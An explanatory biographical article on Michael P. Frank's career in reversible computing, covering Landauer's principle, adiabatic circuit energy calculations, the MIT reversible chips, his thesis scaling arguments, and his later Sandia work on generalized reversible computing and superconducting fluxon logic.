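# Michael P. Frank and his career in reversible computing

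## What is reversible computing, and how did Michael Frank come to it?

Michael P. Frank is an American computer scientist who works on reversible computing, which means computing by steps that a machine could undo, on hardware that recovers most of the energy it uses. Ordinary computers routinely discard information and turn nearly all the energy they draw into heat. Frank has argued since the 1990s that computers cannot keep becoming more energy-efficient for long unless engineers change both of these things. Since July 2024 he has been a senior scientist at Vaire Computing, a London company that designs reversible chips.

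Frank took a bachelor's degree at Stanford University in 1991, then a master's (1994) and a doctorate (1999) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was an assistant professor at the University of Florida from 1999 to 2004. He then moved to the joint engineering college of Florida A&M University and Florida State University (FAMU-FSU) in Tallahassee, where he worked with breaks until 2015. His tenure-track post there ended in 2007. In *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser mentions "an ill-fated attempt to start a business" in 2007-2008. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) says Frank left the field for a while to open an internet café, presumably the same venture. According to his old faculty page, he then spent a postdoctoral year writing a quantum computer simulator, worked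 for several years building electronics for a cosmic-ray detector, and held several teaching posts. In August 2015 he joined Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, where he worked until he left for Vaire.

### Landauer's principle and uncomputation

An operation is logically reversible if its input can be worked out from its output. Flipping a bit is reversible because a second flip restores it, but addition is not, because a sum of 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3.

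In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, connected this kind of loss with heat. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one. If a logic operation merges two states of a memory cell, the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the untracked motions of the surrounding atoms. That is an increase in entropy, and getting rid of entropy means giving off heat. Landauer's principle puts a number on it: losing one bit of information to the environment releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Frank (1999), in *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, the manuscript of his doctoral thesis, gives k ln 2 as 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 K that comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electron volts per bit. (Frank later published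 a derivation of the principle of his own.)

Landauer saw that reversible operations need not release this heat, and that a computer could avoid erasing anything by recording whatever it would otherwise discard. But the record fills the memory, and he supposed that clearing it would release all the heat the computer had avoided so far. On that view, as *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) summarizes it, a computation of t steps must release heat on the order of t × kT ln 2 however the computer is built. Frank points out that Landauer knew the argument was not rigorous and did not claim it was.

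Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found the mistake in 1973. In his method, now known as uncomputation, the machine runs a calculation forward while logging every step, then copies the answer into blank memory, which destroys no information. It then runs the calculation backward, using the log to undo each step until the log and the intermediate results are blank again. Only the input and the answer remain. Bennett worked this out for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, so it applies to anything a computer can calculate. A user will still want to erase old inputs and answers eventually, but the number of bits to erase can be smaller than the number of steps by an arbitrarily large factor.

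The method runs everything twice, which doubles the time, and its log grows with the length of the calculation. In 1989 Bennett published a version that needs much less memory. If an ordinary program takes T steps and S cells of memory, the reversible one takes on the order of T(T/S)^ε steps and S log(T/S) cells, where ε is any positive number the programmer chooses. A smaller ε reduces the slowdown, but the constant factor in the memory requirement grows exponentially with 1/ε. Reversible programs therefore tend to do more work than ordinary ones, and the hardware has to save enough energy on each step to make up for it.

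### Why ordinary chips lose far more than Landauer's minimum

Today's chips operate far above the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits, puts the switching energy of CMOS, the standard transistor technology, at about a million times the limit. Most of that loss comes from how the transistors move charge, regardless of the logic they carry out.

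A chip holds a bit as a voltage on a small capacitance C, made up of a wire and the transistors attached to it. To write a 1, a transistor connects the wire to a supply at a fixed voltage V. A charge of CV flows out of the supply, which gives up an energy of CV². Only half of that ends up stored on the wire. The other half turns to heat on the way:

E(abrupt) = ½CV²

The transistor's resistance does not appear in the formula, so a switch with lower resistance charges the wire faster but wastes just as much energy. When the bit goes back to 0, the half of the energy stored on the wire flows to ground and also becomes heat.

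An adiabatic circuit avoids the sudden drop. Its supply starts at the wire's own voltage and ramps up over a time t, so that the voltage across the transistor stays small throughout. The current is then a steady CV/t. Flowing through a resistance R for a time t, it produces heat equal to the current squared times R times t:

E(ramp) ≈ (RC/t) × CV², for t much longer than RC

The product RC is the wire's natural charging time. To empty the wire, the supply voltage ramps back down and the charge returns to the supply. The supply must be able to take energy back, so it is usually a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth.

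Abruptly charging a wire with capacitance C = 1 femtofarad to V = 1 volt through a transistor with resistance R = 10 kilohms wastes ½CV², or 0.5 femtojoules. RC is 10 picoseconds, so ramping the voltage over 1 nanosecond, a hundred times longer, reduces the loss to a hundredth of CV², or 0.01 femtojoules. The ramp wastes a fiftieth as much energy but takes the whole nanosecond, whereas abrupt charging gets within one percent of full voltage in under 50 picoseconds. The smaller loss is still about 3,500 times kT ln 2.

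Doubling the ramp time halves the loss again, but only up to a point. For real circuits, Thornton adds two terms to the formula. One is a fixed loss that doesn't depend on the ramp time. The other is the loss from leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, which grows with time. If the leakage power is P, the leakage loss equals the loss that shrinks with ramp time at t = CV√(R/P), and slowing the ramp further increases the total loss. Thornton concludes that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little without the speed.

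The fixed residue can be large. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated one popular adiabatic design in a modern 16-nanometer process and found an energy saving of at most about fivefold over ordinary CMOS, at reduced speeds and raised voltages. This is partly because the transistor returning charge to the supply shuts off before the wire is empty, so the remaining charge goes to ground on every cycle. Frank had told Muehlhauser in 2014 that most published adiabatic designs in CMOS had conceptual flaws that needlessly limited their efficiency. The fiftyfold figure above is what the formula allows for a single ideal wire, and a working circuit may not reach it.

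Łukowski and colleagues give two rules for avoiding the remaining energy loss. A transistor must never be turned on while there is a voltage across it, or turned off while current flows through it. Logical reversibility matters because of the first rule. To drain a wire gradually, the supply has to start at the wire's current voltage, so the circuit needs another record of the bit or a way to recompute it. Otherwise, the only way to reset the wire is to connect it to a fixed voltage and lose whatever energy it held. Frank's thesis gives the example of an adiabatic logic family that two engineers, Koller and Athas, devised in 1992. It was not fully logically reversible, and its circuits lost energy on the order of CV² each time they erased a bit. Koller and Athas conjectured, wrongly, that any circuit with a feedback loop would have to do the same.

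So erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit requires a full CV² discharge, which dissipates vastly more energy than kT ln 2. Thornton concludes that the practical value of reversible logic appears "six orders of magnitude sooner" than Landauer's limit would suggest. An engineer who wants to recover switching energy therefore needs reversible logic long before reaching that limit. This matters because critics of the field often object that Landauer's limit is too remote to worry about, and they may be right about the limit itself.

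Frank's own long-term case for reversible computing rests on thermal noise, which will flip a bit that holds too little energy. In his thesis he calculates that a wire needs a switching energy ½CV² of at least kT ln N to switch correctly in all N instances. For a chip with a billion wires to run at a billion cycles a second for 32 years without a thermal error, N is 10²⁷ and the minimum is about 62 kT, or 1.6 electron volts. He gave Muehlhauser a rounder figure of about 1 electron volt (40 kT) for any reliable irreversible device at room temperature, whether it uses superconductors, carbon nanotubes or anything else. A reversible device needs as much energy in each bit, but it does not have to lose that energy at every operation, and in principle the loss can go below kT ln 2.

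How urgent this is depends on how much ordinary switching can still improve. The 0.5 femtojoules in the example is about 3,100 electron volts. If noise were the only limit, that energy could fall by a factor of roughly 2,000, but other obstacles, such as leakage, may well stop progress earlier. In 2014, Frank called efficient reversible computing below the Landauer limit "one of the most difficult, hard-core engineering challenges of our time". He still expected it to prove possible, mainly because nobody had produced a sound proof that it was not.

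### From artificial intelligence to the physics of computing

Frank first encountered these ideas in high school. In a biography for a Santa Fe Institute website, he traces his interest to Bennett and Landauer's July 1985 *Scientific American* article, "The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation". He entered Stanford in 1987 and the next year took a class there with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized building machines molecule by molecule. Frank calls it the world's first class on nanotechnology. In the class, Drexler discussed a reversible computer made of moving molecular parts, which he was then designing at MIT.

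As an undergraduate, Frank focused on artificial intelligence. His degree was in Symbolic Systems, a program that combined computer science with logic and AI. He wrote a 1990 conference paper with Matthew Ginsberg and two others that used crossword puzzles to study search. *Michael Frank's bibliography of publications* (1999) lists his unpublished term papers, including one on a neural network for learning UNIX programs, written for David Rumelhart, a pioneer of neural networks. In 1990-91 he was on the team that won the world championship of the Association for Computing Machinery's collegiate programming contest. According to his 1999 résumé, he added features to Microsoft Works in the summer of 1988 and spent the summers of 1990 and 1991 at the research institute SRI, where he helped develop Tileworld, a simulated environment for testing AI agents.

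He entered MIT in 1991 and continued working on AI for three more years. Jon Doyle supervised his 1994 master's thesis, *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI: Limited Rationality and Abstract Search*, which he wrote in a group that worked on clinical decision-making. In decision-theoretic AI, a program chooses the action with the best expected result. "Limited rationality" refers to the problem that finding the best action takes computing time, which is itself scarce.

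According to his Santa Fe biography, Frank "decided that we really needed faster computers" after his thesis and took up nanoscale computation with the support of a National Science Foundation fellowship. Quanta Magazine instead reports that he changed direction once he realized how much energy AI would use. The account about speed is earlier and in his own words. The two need not conflict, since heat is one limit on how fast a densely packed computer can run, but the later account closely fits current worries about AI's electricity use.

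Frank's first attempt at a new kind of computer used DNA. In 1994 Leonard Adleman had shown that strands of DNA in a test tube could solve a small search problem, and several researchers were looking for a way to make DNA carry out any computation. In September 1995 Frank wrote a doctoral proposal, "Cyclic Mixture Mutagenesis for DNA-Based Computing", which he never published. He describes it as the world's first method for universal computation using DNA chemistry, but that claim is hard to check. *Design and Implementation of Computational Systems Based On Programmed Mutagenesis*, an MIT master's thesis (Khodor, 1998), lists four other proposals for DNA-based Turing machines, by Beaver, by Smith and Schweitzer, by Winfree and by Reif, but does not rank them by date. Frank's proposal is not on the list, as expected for an unpublished document. All of these ideas were a long way from a working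 computer. Khodor's own experiments, on a related scheme that rewrites DNA strands as it copies them, completed the first two cycles of a simple counter.

Frank writes that the method he proposed had to be reversible "for fundamental thermochemical reasons". This requirement led him back to Bennett, whose 1973 paper had already suggested a reversible computer made of enzymes and other biological molecules.

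Meanwhile, MIT's Reversible Computing Project was trying to do the same thing with transistors. Tom Knight and Norman Margolus led the project, and DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded it. In 1993 Knight and his student Saed Younis devised what Frank calls the first complete, fully adiabatic and reversible logic technology in CMOS. According to Quanta Magazine, Frank joined the project as a doctoral student in 1995, but he dates his work there to 1996-1999 on his own site, revcomp.info. In his Santa Fe account, he joined after writing the DNA proposal, so he probably did so no earlier than September 1995. He had changed fields by February 1996, whether or not he had formally joined. That month he took his area exam on quantum computing, and on the 21st he gave a talk at MIT on low-energy computing for implantable medical devices.

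## What did he build and prove at MIT and in Florida?

### The MIT chips

When Frank joined Knight and Margolus's project, the group already had a type of logic to build with, called split-level charge recovery logic (SCRL). In 1978 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, also at MIT, had proposed moving charge back and forth between capacitors and inductors, but their design needed roughly one inductor per logic element, and good inductors are hard to make on a chip. In 1985 Charles Seitz and colleagues at Caltech moved the inductors off the chip and let many gates share them, but left open whether every logic circuit could be built this way. Younis and Knight's charge recovery logic of 1993 could implement any circuit, including circuits with memory, without fine tuning, but it used four wires for every bit. Frank calls it "somewhat baroque", and Younis and Knight soon replaced it with the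 simpler SCRL.

In SCRL, both supply lines of a gate rest at half the full voltage. To compute, one line ramps up to the full voltage while the other ramps down to zero, and the inputs determine which line the output follows. Younis made test chips with adders and multipliers and found that their power fell at lower speeds roughly as expected, within the sensitivity of the measurements.

Frank's group later found a flaw in SCRL. An n-type transistor passes low voltages well but stops conducting properly as the voltage nears the top of its range. In a NAND gate with one input on and the other off, one such transistor has to carry a rising voltage all the way up. Near the top, a voltage difference develops across the transistor, and charge flowing through it dissipates energy as heat. Frank simulated an example with a ramp so slow that the earlier part of it dissipated less than kT, but this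 one transistor still dissipated about 3,000 kT. The fix for a NAND gate was to add a single p-type transistor, which passes high voltages well, in parallel with the weak one.

The group designed four chips, and Frank worked mainly on two of them. With Scott Rixner he designed Tick, an 8-bit processor that used ordinary irreversible circuits to test how complex a reversible instruction set would be. It never worked fully, because the software that checked its layout was inaccurate. Carlin Vieri led the design of XRAM, an adiabatic memory, and of Pendulum, an adiabatic processor with eighteen instructions and 12-bit data. Pendulum could run its programs backward. Reversing a jump requires the address it came from, so programs mark both ends of each jump with paired instructions. Vieri had the chip made in a 0.5-micron process and tested it. Frank helped with the instruction set, and wrote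 a programming language called R and a compiler that translated it into Pendulum's instructions.

Frank's main chip was FlatTop, which he designed with Nicole Love and help from Josephine Ammer, Vieri and others. Johnson (1999), in *A Radical Computer Learns to Think in Reverse*, reported in The New York Times that the name came from a local pool hall. Fredkin had shown that idealized billiard balls could carry out any logic by colliding, with a ball standing for a 1 and its absence for a 0. Margolus then reduced this model to a grid of bits, updated in two-by-two blocks. A lone 1 in a block moves to the opposite corner. Two 1s in opposite corners move to the other two corners, as if they had bounced, and every other pattern stays the same. No two patterns lead to the same result, so the rule is reversible. FlatTop had a 20-by-20 array of small processors, each applying this rule to one block.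 In principle, a large enough array of the chips could compute anything, but it would have been very tedious to program directly.

Frank estimated by hand that FlatTop would lose about 10 femtojoules per cell per cycle, against 20 picojoules for the equivalent ordinary circuit, a 2,000-fold saving. At the end of 1999 the chip had come back from the factory, but nobody had tested it. The estimate also assumed a cycle of 12 microseconds, or about 83,000 cycles a second, while ordinary processors ran at hundreds of millions. At slower speeds, leakage would have dominated the losses. The group had designed FlatTop before it found the flaw in SCRL, so Frank expected the real losses to be higher.

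The adiabatic chips also all lacked an efficient power supply. Recovering energy from the logic helps little if the resonator that supplies the power wastes it, and Frank's estimate for FlatTop left the resonator out. Knight and Matthew Becker built a resonator from a transmission line whose irregularities shaped the wave into the ramps that SCRL needs. As the frequency was lowered, its loss per cycle fell only with the square root of the frequency, while the loss in ideal adiabatic logic falls in direct proportion to the frequency. Frank listed a better resonator as an open problem.

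### The thesis: a penalty on paper, an advantage in physics

Frank took a year off in 1998-99 to work at Stockmaster.com, a friend's web company. He gave his thesis defense talk on May 3, 1999, with Knight as his advisor. Two results in the thesis seem to contradict each other.

Frank and Ammer proved that any completely general method for making programs reversible must sometimes increase either the time or the memory they need by more than a constant factor. The proof gives the computer access to a black box, a source of answers whose workings it cannot inspect. Roughly, the task is to follow a long chain of links, where only the black box can supply the next link. An ordinary machine can erase each link as it moves on, so it needs very little memory. A reversible machine can clear an old link only by recomputing it from a stored earlier one, so it must store many links or retrace much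 of the chain repeatedly.

Bennett's 1989 method, which trades memory against time, is consistent with this result. So is a 1997 method by Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp, which needs no extra memory but can take exponentially longer. The proof doesn't cover methods that rely on how a particular program works. Frank and Ammer conjectured that there is a penalty even without the black box, but did not prove it.

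Frank's second result accounts for the heat released when a computer erases a bit. The standard models of computation count steps and memory cells but leave out this heat. A real machine has to release it through its surface, and as the machine gets larger, its volume grows faster than its surface area.

A compact machine of diameter D, packed with processing elements at a fixed density, contains on the order of D³ of them but has a surface area of order D². Because any cooling system can carry only a limited amount of heat through each square centimeter, the machine can release heat at a rate of order D² at most.

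In an irreversible machine every operation releases at least some fixed amount of heat. The number of operations per second therefore cannot grow faster than the heat removal:

irreversible throughput ∝ D²

In an adiabatic machine the heat per operation is proportional to the speed, as the charging formula implies. An element that runs at a rate f releases heat of order f for each operation and performs f operations a second, so it produces heat at a rate of order f². For the whole machine:

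heat produced ∝ D³f², which must not exceed heat removed ∝ D²

So f has to fall as D^(−1/2) when the machine grows. Multiplying that rate by the D³ elements gives

reversible throughput ∝ D³ × D^(−1/2) = D^(5/2)

The reversible machine's advantage grows as D^(5/2)/D² = D^(1/2). Suppose both machines are at their cooling limits and an engineer makes them 100 times larger in each dimension. Each then has a million times as many elements but only 10,000 times the surface. The irreversible elements must slow down a hundredfold on average, and the reversible ones only tenfold, so the reversible machine ends up ten times faster.

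The algebra is sound if its assumptions hold. One is that the heat per operation keeps falling as the machine slows down. In a real circuit, leakage eventually stops the fall, and from then on the reversible machine, too, releases a fixed amount of heat per operation. It keeps the advantage it has gained, but that advantage stops growing. The advantage also depends on the resonator. With Becker and Knight's design, in which the loss falls in proportion to the square root of the frequency, the same derivation gives an advantage of only D^(1/3), or about 4.6-fold for the machine that is 100 times wider.

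The derivation also requires a compact machine. If a job splits into pieces that never need to communicate, an engineer can spread irreversible processors over a large area and cool each one separately. Reversibility then makes the job no faster, though it still saves floor space. Frank answered that many important jobs, such as simulating a physical system in three dimensions, need constant communication between neighboring parts, and signals take longer to travel between processors that are spread out. When he compared machines of equal mass M on the most favorable pattern of communication, the reversible machine's advantage grew as M^(1/18), so doubling the advantage requires a machine about 260,000 times heavier.

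Frank also argued that a large reversible machine could outperform an irreversible one despite the penalty he and Ammer had proved, by using Bennett's 1989 method on short stretches of the program and erasing a little information at the end of each. The memory each processor needs then grows with the logarithm of the machine's width. Frank treated that logarithm as a constant because no computer can be larger than the observable universe, and admitted that this was "cheating from a pure theoretical perspective".

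Frank also estimated how large a machine must be before reversibility gives it an advantage, which can't be determined from a scaling law alone. According to Frank, the break-even thickness is proportional to the heat that the cooling system can remove per unit area, so a machine with better cooling must be thicker before reversibility helps. He roughly calculated that a break-even machine built with 1999 transistors would cost about $25 billion, even under the most optimistic assumptions. He called that economically infeasible in the body of his thesis, although he promised "real benefits for large-scale supercomputing in the fairly near term" in an abstract on his website. He expected devices that were then mostly theoretical to reduce the break-even size to about a micron.

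### Two-level logic and mechanical resonators

At the University of Florida, Frank turned to simpler circuits. In 2000 he devised two-level adiabatic logic (2LAL), which uses only a high and a low voltage, while SCRL also needed a middle one. A talk from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) describes 2LAL as a slight generalization of Younis and Knight's 1993 logic. *Enhancements to Adiabatic Logic for Quantum Computer Control Electronics* (DeBenedictis, 2020) traces it to an existing circuit for passing bits along a chain, which Frank extended into a full logic family.

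The basic switch in 2LAL is a transmission gate, an n-type and a p-type transistor side by side. Together they conduct well at any voltage, which avoids the problem in SCRL's NAND gate. Four clock signals ramp up, hold, ramp down and hold again, each a quarter of a cycle behind the one before. In the simplest circuit a bit moves along a chain of wires as follows:

1. A 1 on the first wire opens a gate between the second wire and that wire's clock.
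2. The second clock ramps up and gradually charges the second wire, so both wires now hold the 1.
3. The second wire opens another gate, between the first wire and the first clock.
4. The first clock ramps down and takes back the first wire's charge.

The circuit always uses the newer copy of a bit to clear the older one, so it never has to dump charge from a wire in an unknown state. Two transmission gates in series make an AND, because the ramp gets through only if both are on, and two in parallel make an OR. However, each wire is disconnected from any supply for part of the cycle, and leakage can disturb it during that time. Frank, Brocato and colleagues presented a successor without this weakness in *Reversible computing with fast, fully static, fully adiabatic CMOS* (2020).

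Frank told Muehlhauser that in detailed simulations at Florida, 2LAL circuits lost as little as 1 electron volt per transistor per cycle, limited only by leakage. He had seen no other CMOS-based approach as efficient. At the time, an ordinary logic signal carried about 10,000 electron volts, all of which turned to heat when the bit changed. But the 1 electron volt figure is for a single transistor, and a logic gate has several.

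Low energy loss in adiabatic circuits also depends on running them slowly. In *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), Frank measured the energy these circuits lose per operation for each unit of speed. He put the 0.5-micron technology used at MIT at 0.77 electron volts per kilohertz, and a 0.18-micron technology with a newer circuit style at 0.003, about 250 times lower. At a gigahertz, the newer circuit would still lose 3,000 electron volts per operation. It would have to run slower than about 6 kilohertz to lose less than kT ln 2, and leakage would probably become the main source of loss before it reached that speed.

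Frank and Huikai Xie, an electrical engineer at Florida, then set out to supply the missing resonator by driving 2LAL from a micromechanical device, a tiny vibrating structure on a chip. Such devices lose very little energy per cycle, but a simple one produces a smooth sine wave. 2LAL needs clocks that hold steady between ramps, so the resonator had to have a custom shape. According to the University of Florida's *UF Researcher* (2003), the two won $40,000 for the work from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium. Frank was also lobbying chipmakers. He gave a talk at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, where, he said, several managers agreed that the company should look more closely at reversible computing.

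*A fully-adiabatic logic test chip based on the 4-phase 2LAL*, a 2004 proposal by Xie, Frank and colleagues, describes a plan to put the logic and the resonator on one die. In June 2004, Frank wrote in *The AdiaMEMS Project* that MOSIS, a service that arranges chip fabrication for universities, had approved a test chip. According to a University of Florida poster, the team designed a prototype resonator and sent it out for fabrication, and simulations suggested a fiftyfold performance gain over ordinary CMOS in very low-power uses. When Frank surveyed the field in May 2005, he gave only an estimate for the circuits and still listed efficient resonators among the unsolved problems.

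### The 2005 workshop and the years away

Frank also tried to build a field around the work. At both Florida colleges he occasionally taught his own elective, Physical Limits of Computing. In May 2005, by then at FAMU-FSU, he organized what he describes as the first workshop on reversible computing, with help from Sarah Frost of Notre Dame. It was a special session of a computing conference on the Italian island of Ischia.

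In his opening paper, Frank asked for better switches than transistors, better resonators and better design tools. He also warned that if the logic's load varied slightly with the data, the timing of the clock wave would become uncertain, and that uncertainty is itself entropy. Designers would therefore have to keep the load constant, or at least predictable. Above all, he wanted a prototype that measurably lost much less than kT ln 2 per operation, including losses in its clock, while computing something nontrivial. If that proved impossible, he wrote, the attempt might reveal new physics.

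He warned at the workshop that ordinary devices would stop improving by about 2015, and that specialized hardware might then provide another hundredfold gain. Transistors kept improving after that, though more slowly. Few companies had reason to act on the warning in 2005, because their chips were still getting better every year. Frank told Quanta Magazine that reviewers at funding programs would say, "This stuff sounds really useful, industry should be funding it", but that people in industry had no idea what he was talking about.

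After the failed business of 2007-2008, Frank returned to the university without a reversible computing project. As a postdoc, he had helped write a quantum simulator that needed memory only in proportion to the size of the simulated computer, while most simulators need exponentially more. From late 2008 to spring 2012, he helped develop data-acquisition electronics for a low-cost network of cosmic-ray detectors under a National Science Foundation grant. He also lists four years running the senior design course for electrical and computer engineers, and a talk on Bitcoin to a graduate seminar on January 14, 2014.

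### The 2014 interview

That same month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published its interview with him. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, asked about reversible computing because some long-range forecasts assume nanoscale computers, which appear to need reversible computing.

Frank began with the thermal-noise limit on ordinary devices, about 1 electron volt (40 kT) per bit operation. He explained in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005) that noise at that energy corrupts roughly one signal in 2 × 10¹⁷, and a large computer cannot tolerate many more errors than that. Cooling the chip doesn't help, because the refrigerator must expel the same entropy into a room at 300 K and uses up the energy saved. He argued that error-correcting codes don't help either, because the bits that encode a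 value together need at least as much energy as a single reliable bit. This limit is about 55 times Landauer's, but it is less rigid because it depends on the error rate a designer will accept.

Muehlhauser asked why so few people had funded or studied reversible computing. Frank partly blamed two "urban legends", one of which was that John von Neumann had proved that every binary decision must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Von Neumann did give such a figure in a 1949 lecture, but no supporting analysis by him survives. Frank replied that in a deterministic computation the input already fixes the outcome, so making the "decision" need not change the entropy. Even a random outcome only requires moving one bit of entropy into the computer from outside.

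The other legend is that reversible computing would violate Claude Shannon's theorems on the minimum power needed to communicate. Frank said he had searched every page of Shannon's collected works and found nothing about power dissipation. Shannon dealt with the power a signal carries, and his theorems do not prevent a receiver from recovering that energy afterward. Frank said he had a list of about 15 other mistaken arguments against the field.

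These replies refute supposed proofs that reversible computing cannot work, but they do not show that it can, as Frank acknowledged. Laboratory tests had confirmed that charging a capacitor more slowly wastes less energy, but they typically relied on an external resonator, so they did not demonstrate a complete system. A tiny crystal vibrating in a vacuum is a complete system and loses almost no energy, but it only repeats one simple motion. A computer has to pass through a long and complicated series of states. Frank compared this to a roller coaster coasting along a twisting track, and said that whether a machine could do it without losing much of its energy was "the fundamental question that the science of reversible computing has yet to answer definitively".

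Frank told Muehlhauser that the field lacked a complete and realistic quantum-mechanical model of a self-contained machine whose many interacting parts stay in step as they compute. He speculated that some version of the quantum watchdog effect, in which constant monitoring holds a system in its state, might keep the parts synchronized, but he did not know whether it would. He thought the problem needed some of the best minds in quantum physics, and said that with research support he might have gone back to school to work on it himself.

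## What did he work on at Sandia National Laboratories?

Frank gave a remote talk on reversible computing to a Sandia research meeting in March 2014, and in August 2015 he joined the laboratory's Center for Computing Research. Sandia runs very large simulations for national security work, so it has a direct interest in how much electricity computers use. According to Frank's Sandia page, one of his first projects was "chaotic logic", in which the long-term average behavior of a chaotic system encodes the result of a computation. Preliminary simulations suggested that this could work reliably even with signals weaker than thermal noise. After that he worked mainly on which operations have to release heat and how to build circuits that avoid releasing it.

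### Generalized reversible computing

Under Landauer's definition of logical reversibility, resetting a bit to 0 is irreversible, because 0 and 1 both end up as 0. In *Generalized Reversible Computing* (2018), Frank argued that this definition is too strict because it counts inputs that never occur.

Suppose a designer knows that a certain bit is always 1 when a circuit resets it. The reset loses no information, because the old value was already known, and a later step can set the bit back to 1. The circuit can drain the bit's wire adiabatically because the wire always starts at the voltage for 1.

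If the designer is less certain, the minimum heat depends on the probabilities. A bit that is 1 with probability p has an entropy, measured in bits, of

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Resetting the bit moves this entropy into the surroundings and releases at least H × kT ln 2 of heat. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, H is 1, which gives Landauer's usual figure. If the bit is 1 in 99 cases out of 100, H is about 0.08. If it is always 1, H is zero.

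Frank proved that a deterministic operation can avoid Landauer's heat if and only if all the inputs that can actually occur lead to different outputs. He had already discussed the role of probabilities in a 2016 paper with his Sandia colleague Erik DeBenedictis and two others.

The rule allows much simpler hardware. Theorists usually built reversible circuits from gates that are reversible for every input, such as the Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit when the first two are both 1. An engineer who needs only the AND of two bits can write the result onto a wire known to hold 0, and later clear the wire using the same two inputs. A few transistors in series can do this, as in 2LAL. If the wire doesn't hold 0 at the start, the circuit discharges it and turns its energy into heat, whereas a Toffoli gate whose third bit starts with the wrong value gives a wrong answer but stays reversible.

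Engineers had designed circuits of this kind since the 1970s, so Frank's theory mostly explained existing practice. It also gave software developers a better set of operations. In a 2019 talk, *Why reversible computing is the only way forward for general digital computing*, he described work with the computer scientists Wille and Zulehner on software that converts logic functions into adiabatic circuits.

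The definition mattered because an experiment seemed to contradict Landauer. In 2016 López-Suárez, Neri and Gammaitoni reported a micro-electromechanical OR gate that lost less than kT of energy per operation. The gate was irreversible by the usual definition, since an output of 1 could have come from any of three inputs. If such a gate can run below Landauer's limit, heat loss appears not to depend on logical reversibility.

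Frank replied that the gate was performing a conditionally reversible OR, which writes its result over a known starting value and keeps the inputs, so no information is lost. On this reading, the experiment refutes the traditional definition but not Landauer's principle. The reply works for a single gate whose inputs survive. But a computer that reuses its memory must eventually clear the output too, and it can avoid Landauer's heat only by using the inputs to do so while they still exist.

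### Erasing a copy

In *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, Frank (2019) derived the principle from this difference between clearing a bit blindly and clearing it with the help of other bits. He started with an apparent counterexample involving a random bit that is unrelated to anything else in the computer. A machine can move the bit's randomness into the environment, let the environment scramble it, and then move one random bit back. This erases the original value but need not increase the total entropy, because the machine has only exchanged one unknown bit for another.

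A computed bit is different. Let X be a random bit and Y a copy of it. Each has an entropy of 1 bit on its own, but the pair together also has only 1 bit, because X determines Y. The overlap is called mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

Suppose a machine erases Y without using X. Y's value passes into the motions of the surrounding atoms, which soon scramble it beyond anyone's ability to trace. The machine can still draw a random bit back into Y, but that bit will not be correlated with X. The pair now has 2 bits of entropy instead of 1, with no compensating decrease in the environment's entropy. Total entropy has therefore risen by k ln 2, so the process releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

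The machine could instead uncompute Y by flipping it whenever X is 1. Since Y equals X, this always sets Y to 0. No information goes into the environment, so there is no minimum amount of heat that the machine must release. Every bit in a computer other than its inputs is a function of other bits, as Y is of X. Ordinary chips overwrite such bits without using the bits that determine them, so they continually release at least the heat that Landauer's principle requires.

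Frank called the argument "absolutely mathematically rigorous". The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion depends on the physical premise that nobody can keep track of the atoms in the environment, which Frank regards as part of what "thermal environment" means. He wrote that specialists had understood the argument for at least 20 years, and he credited Anderson, one of his co-authors in 2016, with discussing it in print.

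Frank then worked with Karpur Shukla (at Carnegie Mellon, then Flame University, then Brown) to restate the theory in terms of quantum thermodynamics. In his 2019 talk, Frank said the field still needed the complete quantum model he had called for in 2014. He and Shukla published a survey in the journal *Entropy* in 2021.

### Computing with fluxons

An adiabatic circuit needs clock signals to drive every gate. In late 2016, Frank began developing a scheme without them, which he called asynchronous ballistic reversible computing. "Ballistic" means that each signal carries its own energy from one device to the next, like the balls in Fredkin's billiard-ball computer.

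Billiard balls have to collide at exactly the right moment. If one arrives slightly late, both leave at slightly wrong angles, and the error grows exponentially over later collisions. In Frank's scheme, each pulse arrives at a device alone, and the device has an internal state that earlier pulses may have changed.

One such device is a barrier that opens or closes whenever a pulse A reaches its control input. A later pulse, B, passes through if the barrier is open and bounces back if it is closed. B's path depends on whether A arrived, but not on exactly when, as long as there is a clear gap between the two. Small timing errors only add up from one device to the next, so the circuit needs resynchronizing only occasionally. Lewis, Frank and colleagues explain in *Asynchronous Ballistic Reversible Computing using Superconducting elements* (2020) that this barrier and a "rotary", which passes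 each pulse on to the next port around, are together enough for any computation.

*Asynchronous Ballistic Reversible Fluxon Logic* (Frank, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposed using fluxons as the pulses. Magnetic flux through a superconducting loop comes only in whole quanta. A fluxon is a single quantum that moves like a particle along a long Josephson junction, a line formed by two superconductors with a weak link between them. It loses little energy as it travels, and its polarity can represent a bit, but it has no equivalent in ordinary transistor circuits.

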